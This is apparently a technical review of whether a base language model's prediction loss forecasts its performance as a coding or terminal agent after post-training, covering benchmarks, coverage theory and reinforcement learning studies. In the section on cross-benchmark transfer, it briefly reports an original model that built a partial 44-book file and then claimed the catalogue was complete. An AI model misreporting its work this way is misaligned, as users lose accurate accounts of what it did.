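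In the *continuation* test, the base model takes over from the agent and has up to three steps to finish the task. The score is pass@K, the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts passes the tests, so any edit that works counts. One base model responded with ordinary prose instead of an action 48% of the time, and more than half of those responses contained an invented tool result or user message. To get actions, the researchers wrote the first few characters of the action themselves. With 32 attempts per DeepSWE task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.8% and Nemotron-3-Nano 2.5%.

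Yu and colleagues ran all three tests on ten base models and compared the results with the scores of the same models after post-training. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when the orders are reversed. The table gives the correlations with SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The first four rows use DeepSWE trajectories, and the rest use ordinary coding benchmarks.

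| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the decisive step | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Loss on all steps | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| Continuation, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| RepoBench XFirst | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| MBPP | 0.091 | 0.036 |
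| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |

The ordinary benchmarks are probably poor predictors partly because they are too easy for these models. Scores on MBPP, which tests writing short programs, range only from 67 to 86, while the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified range from 39 to 81. Predicting a program's output seems closer to what an agent needs to do, since it requires reasoning about what code does when it runs.

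The lower figures for Terminal-Bench come mostly from two models. Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B ranks ninth on SWE-bench Verified and sixth on Terminal-Bench. A single ordering of the base models can't match both benchmarks' rankings.

These tests cover less of long-horizon agency than the correlations might suggest. By the decisive step, the stronger agent has usually found the right file and may have explained the cause of the bug. If it worked out the cause at step 9, its edit at step 15 may only put that conclusion into code. A base model could predict that edit very well and have no chance of reaching step 15 alone. The loss is also teacher-forced, so it doesn't measure how a model handles its own mistakes.

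### How much ten models can settle

With ten models and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / 990

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A correlation of 0.964 means that the squared differences add up to 6, and 0.915 means that they add up to 14. Swapping two neighbouring models adds 2. The ranking by loss on the decisive step is therefore the equivalent of three such swaps away from a perfect match, and the ranking by loss on all steps is seven away.

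The agent scores are too close together to support such a fine distinction. The top three models scored 80.6, 79.0 and 78.0 on SWE-bench Verified, and the next three scored 71.3, 70.7 and 69.2. With a different 500 issues, each score could easily have moved by two points. If that had reversed the top three, the sum of squared rank differences for a ranking that matched the original order perfectly would have risen from 0 to 8, which equals the gap between 6 and 14.

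Yu and colleagues describe their correlations as indicative and give no confidence intervals. By a standard approximation, the 95% intervals for the rank correlations are about 0.84 to 0.99 for loss on the decisive step, 0.66 to 0.98 for loss on all steps, 0.40 to 0.96 for RepoBench and −0.83 to 0.33 for HumanEval. The study therefore gives good evidence that loss on agent trajectories ranks these models better than HumanEval does, but very little evidence that loss on the decisive step ranks them better than loss on all steps. The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks, is 0.965 for the decisive step and 0.960 for all steps.

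Averaging loss over a whole run dilutes the tokens that decide its outcome, yet the average ranked these ten models nearly as well. A defender of loss would expect this if better models are better at nearly every kind of token.

The ten models also provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Three come from NVIDIA's Nemotron family and two from DeepSeek, and larger models in a family usually beat smaller ones on almost any measure. The comparison does not test loss against a simple baseline such as parameter count. Differences between developers could also produce some of the correlation. A developer that includes many agent trajectories in pretraining will get a lower loss on trajectories and will probably also work harder on post-training for agents.

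According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. The correlations with this benchmark may therefore partly reflect how much public code each model has memorised.

### Preferring a fix that works

Another result from the multiple-choice test casts doubt on the use of loss on the decisive step. Yu and colleagues also scored the test by likelihood alone. They calculated the model's loss on each of the four actions separately and took the action with the lowest loss as its choice. On the DeepSWE questions, the ten models averaged 26.9%, hardly better than guessing, and the best reached 28.3%. The same models averaged 41.1% when they were shown all four actions together.

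A model can have an equally low loss on a fix that works and on fixes that don't. In code, the two can differ by one character, which barely affects the loss over an action of several hundred bytes. On questions from SWE-bench Verified, choosing by loss did somewhat better (36.7%), but was still far below the 50.4% for choosing from all four together.

This makes it less clear why loss on the decisive step ranks the models so well. That loss may mainly measure how well a model predicts competent code edits of any kind. Ranking the ten models by their loss on the *rejected* actions would help test this. If that ranking matched the agent scores equally well, it would hardly matter that the tests had certified the action.

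The correlation also depends on the test's settings. The multiple-choice test's rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.61 when the questions came from SWE-Pro. For the continuation test on SWE-bench Verified's own tasks, the correlation was 0.988 when models had 16 attempts but 0.906 when they had 32, because the extra attempts moved the best models closer to the maximum score and left two of them tied. A developer choosing a base model would have to pick the settings before knowing which would work best.

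### Predicting agents without measuring loss

*APTBench* (2025) also turns successful agent runs into questions for base models, some multiple-choice and some text completion. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of its multiple-choice questions about software engineering and judged 43% invalid, because the answer marked correct was wrong or another option was just as good. One question had two identically worded options, only one of which was marked correct. They rejected 90% of the questions about handling errors, the ability closest to recovering from mistakes. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival test and relied largely on automated review, but that doesn't easily explain the identical options.

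Yet *APTBench* predicted agent performance well. On the same ten models, its average scores for software and research questions had rank correlations of 0.879 and 0.903 with SWE-bench Verified. One of its components, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with recorded research actions in Chinese, reached 0.988, compared with 0.964 for loss on the decisive step. But that component was the best of about twenty, so some of its correlation is probably due to luck.

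Overlap with Chinese research actions probably correlates with the ability to fix Python bugs because the ten models differ so much in general quality that many unrelated tests rank them in nearly the same order. The same may be true of loss. A high correlation across models of very different quality is useful for choosing between them, but it's weak evidence that a test measures agency in particular.

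*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts agent scores from a small set of ordinary test questions. These come from a pool of about 60,000 questions in 19 benchmarks, covering instruction following, planning, reasoning and other skills. PACE favours questions that better agents tend to get right and questions that capture much of the variation between models. It then uses a linear formula to turn a model's results on the chosen questions into a predicted agent score.

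With 60,000 questions and only 14 models, many questions will match the agent scores by coincidence. To deal with this, Song and colleagues leave out one model at a time, choose the questions and fit the formula on the other 13, and predict the left-out model's score. Across four agent benchmarks, the average error was below 4 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. It cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

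HumanEval and MBPP are in the pool, even though their total scores were useless for ranking NVIDIA's ten models. A benchmark that is too easy overall can still contain a few questions that separate good agents from bad ones. The method saves money on evaluating finished models, but all 14 models could already work as agents, so it is not yet known whether the same questions would identify the best base model to train.

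### Holding the post-training fixed

Comparing models from different developers mixes the quality of the base model with the quality of its post-training. To separate these, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of their base models exactly the same way, for 1,000 steps on 16.8 billion tokens.

| Base model | BPB on the decisive step (SWE-Pro) | SWE-bench Verified after identical fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified, public version |
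|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 61.2 | 69.2 |

The three models are in the same order in all three columns. But a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six, and when DeepSWE trajectories were used instead of SWE-Pro's, ranking the models by loss put one pair in the wrong order.

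Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran a more controlled experiment while developing its model Composer 2. It started from one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and continued its pretraining on mostly code with three different amounts of compute. All three resulting models then went through the same fine-tuning on a small dataset and the same reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts coding tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. Models with lower loss after fine-tuning earned higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

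This is the most direct evidence that a lower loss leads to a better agent, because the architecture, the starting model and all the later training were the same. But there are only three points, and a fixed number of steps can't show whether the models with lower loss would end up better or had just started ahead. The large run also exposed the model to more code as well as lowering the loss, so the result shows that loss is a good gauge of progress within one recipe, not that any other way of lowering it would help as much.

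The relationship between loss and agent performance is much weaker across models trained with different recipes, as Cursor's choice of a base model shows. The company compared three open models by their total loss on its own private code, which none of them could have seen in training. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest loss, at 11.75 million (the report doesn't name the unit), followed by Kimi K2.5 at 13.81 million and GLM-5 at 14.11 million. The company nevertheless chose Kimi K2.5, which ran efficiently on Cursor's systems and did best on a test of knowledge about software libraries, scoring 83.2% to DeepSeek's 68.9%.

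Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 have nearly equal loss, with Kimi K2.5's about 2% lower. Their released versions differ much more as agents, and GLM-5 is the better one. It scored 42.7 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On Terminal-Bench the scores were 59.6 and 47.3. Cursor then raised Kimi K2.5's CursorBench score to 61.3 through continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. That gain of 25 points is nearly four times the CursorBench gap between the two released models.

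Cursor ignored agent benchmarks when choosing a base model, reasoning that reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's long-horizon abilities. If that is right, a base model's loss can indicate how good a starting point it is, but someone forecasting the agent's abilities would also need to know what further training the developer plans.

### Loss on which text

Cursor measured loss on code, and Yu and colleagues measured it on agent trajectories. A forecast of agent performance based on the Chinchilla law assumes that loss on web text predicts that performance, but neither comparison shows that it does.

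There is some evidence that loss on specialised text predicts benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Compression represents intelligence linearly*, which found that benchmark scores rise almost linearly as loss on text from the same field falls. They also cite work by Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto showing that benchmark scores correlate with loss on particular kinds of text strongly enough to help developers choose pretraining data. Both findings depend on matching the text to the task.

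IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its developers track bits per byte (BPB) on held-out agent trajectories throughout pretraining, because BPB changes smoothly and can be measured without having the model generate anything. They also test the separate abilities that long tasks require, but they don't report how well the trajectory loss predicted the finished agent's performance. The later stages of training included trajectories from more than a million automatically built tasks, so part of any fall in the loss would come from the model learning what such trajectories look like.

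DeepSeek (2026) compared three of its base models by bits per byte on internal documents, private code and academic material, but not on agent trajectories. The new model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the lowest loss on every set, although it has about a third as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that V4.1-Flash would make a strong base model.

V4-Pro, however, scored higher on 12 of the 16 public text benchmarks, including one of factual knowledge (55.2 against 42.3) and one of long documents (51.5 against 45.2). The new model led on the other four, including both coding benchmarks. Its training data included more recent code, which may have helped it predict the company's recent documents without making it better at everything else. A reader who saw only the loss figures would have expected the new model to lead on more benchmarks, though a developer who wanted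 a coding agent might still be right to prefer it.

Outsiders can't make any of these comparisons for the most capable agents. DeepSeek notes that loss can't be measured through the interfaces that developers of closed models provide. Cursor's table of base models therefore has no loss figures for GPT-5.4 or for the Claude and Gemini models it lists. Unless the developers publish comparable figures, outsiders can't test whether loss explains the growth in these models' time horizons.

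### Why average loss can pick the wrong starting point

Even when loss is measured on the right text, the model with the lower average loss may be the worse one to train further. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites five papers, the earliest by Liu and others in 2022, in which starting from a better next-token predictor didn't ensure better results on later tasks. The paper explains this through *coverage*, the probability a model puts on good answers, including ones it rarely gives.

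Suppose that every question has one right answer and that the training data always give it. A *broad* model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on every question. A *narrow* model gives it 0.9 on four questions out of five but only 0.0001 on the fifth. Their average losses per answer are:

- broad: −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats
- narrow: 0.8 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.0001) = 1.93 nats

The narrow model has the lower loss and is right 72% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 10% for the broad model. But with 32 attempts at each question, the broad model answers 97% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with only 80% for the narrow model. Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward, and the broad model would produce some on almost every question, whereas the narrow model would produce almost none on a fifth of them.

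Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a whole answer drawn from the data, π is the answer's probability in the data and π̂ is its probability under the model. The profile is the share of answers to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a lower profile is better. With N = 32, it is 0 for the broad model and 0.2 for the narrow one. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which can hide how often the ratio is very large.

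Good coverage is provably necessary and sufficient for *Best-of-N*, a method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With about N attempts, the remaining failure rate is roughly Cov_N. The theory is less complete for reinforcement learning, where some form of coverage is thought to be necessary but this has not been proven.

A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage, through the inequality

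Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

but the KL divergence here is for the whole answer. At Chinchilla's 0.23 nats per token, that is 46 nats for a 200-token answer. Guaranteeing that the model covers 90% of such answers would then take about 10²⁰⁰ attempts. If this were the true cost, drawing several answers would be useless on any long task.

In practice it works much better than that, and the main result of Chen and colleagues helps explain why. They prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, without the same penalty for length. Suppose that one answer in a million is "yes" and the rest are "no", and that a training set of 1,000 answers contains no "yes". The best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of zero, so its KL divergence from the true distribution is infinite, but it still covers all but one answer in a million.

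They also trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage didn't depend on length. During training, KL divergence kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. When a model had many attempts, coverage predicted its success better than KL divergence did, and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence meant passing over better ones. With few attempts, the two measures predicted success about equally well.

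This supports next-token training as a preparation for agents, but the theory assumes that some model in the class can match the data exactly, which real language models can't do. It also assumes that the data contain good answers often enough. If the data show recovery from a certain kind of error in only one of 10,000 such situations, a model that matched the data perfectly would still need thousands of attempts to produce one recovery.

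Coverage is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the true probability of a human answer. Yu and colleagues' continuation test comes closest to measuring it, since it counts the tasks on which at least one of several attempts succeeds. Loss on the decisive step is still an average, so it could favour the narrow model over the broad one. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation was 0.930 for the continuation test and 0.833 for loss on the decisive step. We would expect this difference if coverage matters, but ten models are too few to establish that.

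Cursor's results suggest that later training can do more than make a model more likely to give answers it already gives occasionally. Coverage would matter most if training could do only that. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, the average score and the best score out of several attempts both rose. The model apparently began to find some solutions that it would not have found before in that many attempts, and the base model's coverage at the start would not have shown how many.

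## What agent data and reinforcement learning add

If later training can give a model abilities that its base version lacked, the base model's loss can't reflect those abilities. Base models may have no agency, so that later training has to create it, or they may have agency that is too unreliable to be useful, so that later training only has to make it more reliable.

In early 2025, some sceptics argued that pretraining doesn't instil agency. Telling a model to think step by step had improved its reasoning almost as soon as people tried it, but nobody had found a prompt that made a base model pursue a goal persistently. The sceptics expected that if pretraining taught agency, it would have surfaced by GPT-4. Others replied that prompting hadn't produced long, exploratory chains of reasoning either. Those came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and fine-tuning on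 a thousand examples later brought out the same behaviour in another model. A little fine-tuning might therefore bring out an ability long before prompting alone can.

### Running a base model as an agent

Agent software normally expects a model that follows instructions, which a base model does badly. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, by researchers at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses a method called ASAP that treats an agent's log as a document for the base model to continue:

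1. The log opens with the task and the first three steps of a run by a post-trained model. These steps may look through the code, but they don't contain the fix.
2. The base model continues the log with a thought and a command.
3. The software runs the command, adds the output to the log and asks for the next step, up to a limit of 30.
4. If the model tries to submit its work before editing anything, or repeats an action without making progress, the software adds a short hint. If the model does the same thing again, the run ends.

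On SWE-bench Verified, the base version of MiMo-V2.5 fixed 37.7% of the issues, and the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 34.2%. Yu and colleagues had obtained only 20.2% with the same Qwen model.

The researchers also varied the amount and form of the help on a sample of 100 issues. The table shows the percentage fixed per attempt.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three reference steps | 33.0 | 42.0 |
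| One reference step | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| No reference steps | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Log written in JSON, a rigid data format | 4.3 | 14.7 |

The three reference steps raised Qwen's score by 9 points and MiMo's by 14, but both models still fixed about a quarter of the issues without them. The format of the log had a larger effect. In the first three rows, the log mixed plain headings and tags, which probably resembles text the models had seen in pretraining. Each model's weights were the same in every row, so its loss on any fixed text was too. A base model's failure in ordinary agent software is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

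The base models were also inconsistent. Given eight attempts at each issue, MiMo fixed 59.4% at least once but only 16% in all eight. An older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fixed 24.2% at least once and none in all eight.

These results are evidence against the claim that base models have no agency, at least for small repairs. They are weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary text, because the developers may have included agent trajectories in pretraining.

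### Adding trajectories during pretraining

The same researchers could look at this more directly in their own 30-billion-parameter model because they knew what went into each of its five pretraining stages. They ran the model as an agent at the end of each stage.

| End of stage | Training data | Context length (tokens) | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher-quality text, questions and instructions | 8,000 | 10.15% |
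| 3 | Agent trajectories added | 32,000 | 27.30% |
| 4 | Trajectories continued | 128,000 | 29.95% |
| 5 | Trajectories continued | 256,000 | 30.65% |

The model learned the format of an agent's work before it could do much of that work. By the end of the second stage, 97% of its tool calls were valid, but only 36% of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code. That share rose to 64% after the third stage.

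We can't tell how much of the jump in the third stage came from the trajectories, because the context was lengthened at the same time. The test also put the second-stage model at a disadvantage, since the researchers had to extend its context beyond the 8,000 tokens it had trained on. Training one copy on long documents without trajectories, and another on short trajectories without the longer context, would help separate the causes.

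The model that fixed 10.15% of issues had a three-step head start but, by design, had seen no agent trajectories. It may have fixed some issues from memory, since SWE-bench Verified uses public code. Still, the model apparently learned a weak form of the ability from ordinary text. This is more than the sceptics expected, though still far too weak for a usable agent.

The study doesn't report the model's loss at each stage, but it compares agent performance with an average of conventional benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. Over the last third of the third stage, that average rose by 0.09 points while the share of issues fixed rose by 4.35 points. In the second stage, the benchmark average rose by 2.31 points and the agent score by only 0.73, so the general benchmarks were a poor guide to which stage improved agent performance more.

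### Base models and their post-trained versions

The next table compares each base model with the version its developer released after post-training. The figures are percentages of runs on SWE-bench Verified, except in the second row, which covers what the models did after a test failed.

| | Qwen base | Qwen post-trained | MiMo base | MiMo post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue fixed | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
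| Valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with no patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

Both base models already ran tests in most of their attempts, but they were much worse at using a failed test to revise the code and at deciding that they had finished. These skills are close to recovering from errors and acting without supervision. Post-training roughly doubled the rate of valid new edits in both models.

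Much of MiMo's gain came from producing a patch more often. When the base model produced a patch, it was right about 58% of the time. If post-training had only reduced the share of runs without a patch, with the same accuracy, MiMo would have fixed about 57% of the issues. That would account for roughly half of the rise to 74%, assuming the runs without a patch were on issues of similar difficulty. By the same calculation, producing more patches accounts for only about a quarter of Qwen's gain.

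However, the two versions were tested under different conditions. The base models had the reference steps and hints, while the post-trained models used the original agent software without them. The choice of software can affect scores as much as the training does. Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2% for the post-trained Qwen, which is 20 points above its score in this study and a larger gap than the 15 points between the study's base and post-trained versions.

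A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much imitation alone can do. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them in the original software. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 37.5%, while the developer's own version reached 49.4% in the same software, so the developer's post-training added a good deal that this light fine-tuning did not. The two weakest models gained about 12 points each over their base scores, and the two strongest gained only about 3.

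### The same objective with different text

Adding trajectories to pretraining changes the text but not the objective, so the jump in the third stage is evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can't teach an agent's skills. But the jump doesn't support forecasting those skills from loss on web pages, which can stay the same while loss on trajectories falls.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system meant to supply the kind of text that ordinary pretraining lacks. The system builds tasks from professional work and has an independent agent attempt each one. If the supplied files turn out to contain the difficult part of the work already, the system rebuilds the task so that the agent has to do that part. It then extends the accepted tasks with requirements that depend on earlier results.

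They collected 2,852 trajectories on these tasks from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaging 53 turns each, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on them by ordinary next-token prediction. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. Two other teams had fine-tuned the same model on far more trajectories and scored lower, with 52.8% from 32,000 trajectories and 49.4% from 327,200. The tasks behind the largest set took about 11 turns on average. Longer trajectories may explain part of the advantage, though the sets differed in other ways.

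Many of the 2,852 training trajectories probably ended in failure. Zou and colleagues kept 93% of the trajectories they collected, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 50% of a sample of 100 tasks. If its success rate was the same across all tasks, at least 46% of the training trajectories failed. The model trained on them seems to have learned useful habits even from the failed ones.

In one trial with a 12-hour limit, the models had to combine several views of a scene into a three-dimensional reconstruction. The original model scored well on a measure it had designed and stopped after 12 minutes. The fine-tuned model tested its work by leaving out one view at a time, found that parts of the scene were missing and kept improving the method. Its final score was 27% higher. This case is only an example, but in it the fine-tuned model showed the sort of persistence that the sceptics thought was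 absent.

Qwen3.5-27B had already been through its developer's post-training, so the experiment shows what more trajectories add to an existing agent, not that they can create agency from nothing. Its scores also rose on all five reasoning benchmarks, including mathematics, which suggests that some of the gain came from imitating a stronger model in general. The training objective was next-token prediction, but a post-trained model generated the trajectories, so predicting them can pass on abilities that other kinds of training produced.

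Imitation can also make an agent worse. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the original model answered 77 of 100 correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and the fine-tuned model answered 73. They built the 200 training examples from a dataset's annotations instead of recording a capable agent at work. Examples built this way go straight to the right documents, so a model trained on them learns little about what to do when a search fails.

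### Training on the model's own runs

Reinforcement learning changes both the text that a model learns from and the weight that each piece of text receives. In ordinary training, each update raises the probability of the recorded text:

update ∝ ∇ ln q(recorded text)

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. Leaving out refinements that keep training stable, the update is

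update ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ ln q(rollout i)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward for the group. Only tokens that the model wrote count towards q, though it predicts them after reading the environment's replies. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the update raises the probability of the two successful runs with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of the six failures with a weight of 0.25 each.

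A successful run may include a mistaken edit, a failed test and a repair. The model then trains on the repair in a context created by its own mistake, which would be missing from teacher forcing on an expert's record. But the update also raises the probability of the mistaken edit, because every token in a successful run gets the same weight. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final outcome in this way can therefore favour recovering from mistakes over avoiding them.

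Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on multi-turn programming and on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. They then gave the original and trained models the same histories and compared the quality of their next actions. They measured quality in programming by the share of tests the code passed, and in FrozenLake by the exact value of each move, which they could calculate.

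| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's next action was better, all histories | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model's next action was better, after a planted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success after a planted error, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success after a planted error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

After an error, the trained model's actions were clearly better than the original's, but on ordinary histories they were no better and perhaps slightly worse. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

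A test that supplies a history and scores the next step could therefore miss the improvement entirely, unless the histories contained errors. Loss on an expert's trajectories is one such test. Zhu and colleagues measured the quality of actions, not loss, but loss would have the same problem.

The gain also depended on having enough turns to recover from mistakes. With fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. An agent like this may be a poor choice for work with irreversible steps, where the first action must be right.

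Reinforcement learning can also train a model to manage its memory. Cursor lets Composer 2 summarise its own work when its context fills up, and gives the final reward to every token in the run, including the summaries. Runs tend to fail when a summary omits an essential fact, so training makes such summaries less likely. Prediction loss on a complete record would not measure this ability.

### Sharpening or new ability

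None of this shows that reinforcement learning creates abilities. It may only make a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally, which is often called sharpening.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

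Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained models' solutions were also fairly probable under the base models. Training made the models right more often, but on fewer problems.

Their tests did not include agents that act over many turns, and they named training such agents as a possible way past the limit. Composer 2 was trained this way. Its average and best scores both rose, which Cursor sees as evidence of new solutions.

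Results for the best of a few attempts can't settle the dispute, though, because Yue and colleagues' trained models were also ahead when k was small and fell behind only as k grew. Cursor's stronger evidence is that its average and best results kept rising together, with no sign of a trade-off. Cursor also never trained on the same prompt twice, which may have helped to preserve variety.

Zhai and colleagues allowed many more attempts. After reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems they had used for imitation, their agent answered 81 of the 100 two-step questions at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the original model. It gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Nor do 64 failures prove that the original model can't answer a question, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would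 fail all 64 about half the time. There is stronger evidence of a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation, because the agent trained by reinforcement learning answered nine questions that the imitator didn't, while the imitator answered only one that the other agent didn't.

Across four interactive benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the trained model stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. But *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, concludes that the limits of base models remain "largely unbreached", partly because a model that learns from its own attempts rarely produces anything far from what it already tends to produce.

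Much of this disagreement comes from counting single steps in one case and whole runs in the other. Suppose a task needs 50 correct actions in a row, and the base model takes each with a probability of 0.8. It would complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so almost no test would detect the ability. If training raises each probability to 0.98, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. Training only made actions the base model usually got right more reliable, but over any practical number of attempts, completing the task would look like a new ability. Learning to repair wrong actions could have the same effect, even if no individual action became more accurate.

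Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the probabilities. On Terminal-Bench, the original model gave the trained model's individual actions only somewhat lower probability than its own. Over whole successful runs, the difference in log-probability between the two models added up to about 228 nats, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹. Some of that difference must come from wording, since the total includes the agent's written reasoning. The trained model also gave successful runs produced by the original model a log-probability about 26 nats higher than the original model did. So sharpening occurred, along with a much larger shift towards runs that the original model would almost never have written in that form.

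### Whether the habits transfer

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an agent on one set of tasks improves its performance on others, which would not happen if it had learned only the quirks of its training tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsing, and its success rate rose on five outside benchmarks. It rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, although the training tasks included no software engineering, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

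Training also changed how the model worked. Across 731 matched software tasks, the share of runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. In an office task about a library catalogue, the original model made a partial file of 44 books, read the file back and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and checked that both contained the same 347 authors.

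The reward gave no direct credit for tests, so the change is some evidence of a general habit of checking. But it did give low-scoring runs credit for using tools and finishing normally, which may explain part of the improvement. Mehta and colleagues also ran the full training only once and didn't measure how much each stage contributed. Because the model rarely succeeded even in four attempts, they fine-tuned it on 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. When every attempt in a group fails with the same reward, the update from that group is zero.

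During the second pass over the 363 tasks, the model's outputs became less varied and its training reward fell. Performance dropped further in the third pass. The kind of narrowing Yue and colleagues describe may depend partly on how often a model sees the same problems.

### Loss before and after post-training

If post-training makes agents better while raising their loss on ordinary text, loss can't be used to compare a base model with an agent. The direct measurements of this rise in loss come from older chatbots. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained on human preferences, a form of post-training that rewards responses people like. The post-trained versions had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text, which included web pages, scientific papers and news. They had higher perplexity even on conversations with chat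 assistants, so testing on text that resembles a model's new task doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

Further training on each collection failed to close the gap. However, the post-trained models were much more confident on their own output, giving their first-choice token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is a real trade-off. A good predictor of human text has to spread probability over everything a person might write next, while an agent with a plan has to be able to predict its own actions. Low uncertainty about its own next words doesn't establish that a model has a plan, because a model stuck in a loop is also very confident.

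*BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 in the chat version of Llama-2-7B and by nearly 3 in a post-trained OLMo model. For a base model with a perplexity of 8, an increase of 4 would add 0.41 nats per token, more than Chinchilla's excess loss under the original scaling law. Yet the chat version of Llama predicted text better than the base version in 17 of the 26 kinds of context where the study found a consistent difference between them.

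More training does not necessarily damage a model's probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can make random choices with stated probabilities. Instruction tuning made them worse at this, but continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 on trillions of tokens, mostly code, did not. This is only indirect evidence about loss, because the test has models make choices rather than predict existing text.

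Reinforcement learning for agents may raise the loss less than these older methods did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025) both report that models forget fewer of their earlier skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, apparently because they learn from their own outputs. These studies measured skills on other tasks, however, and a model can keep a skill while its probabilities for ordinary text get worse. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point:

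objective = average reward − β × KL(q ‖ q₀)

Here q₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty's strength. The divergence is an average over the model's own responses, so the penalty does not directly protect its predictions of human text.
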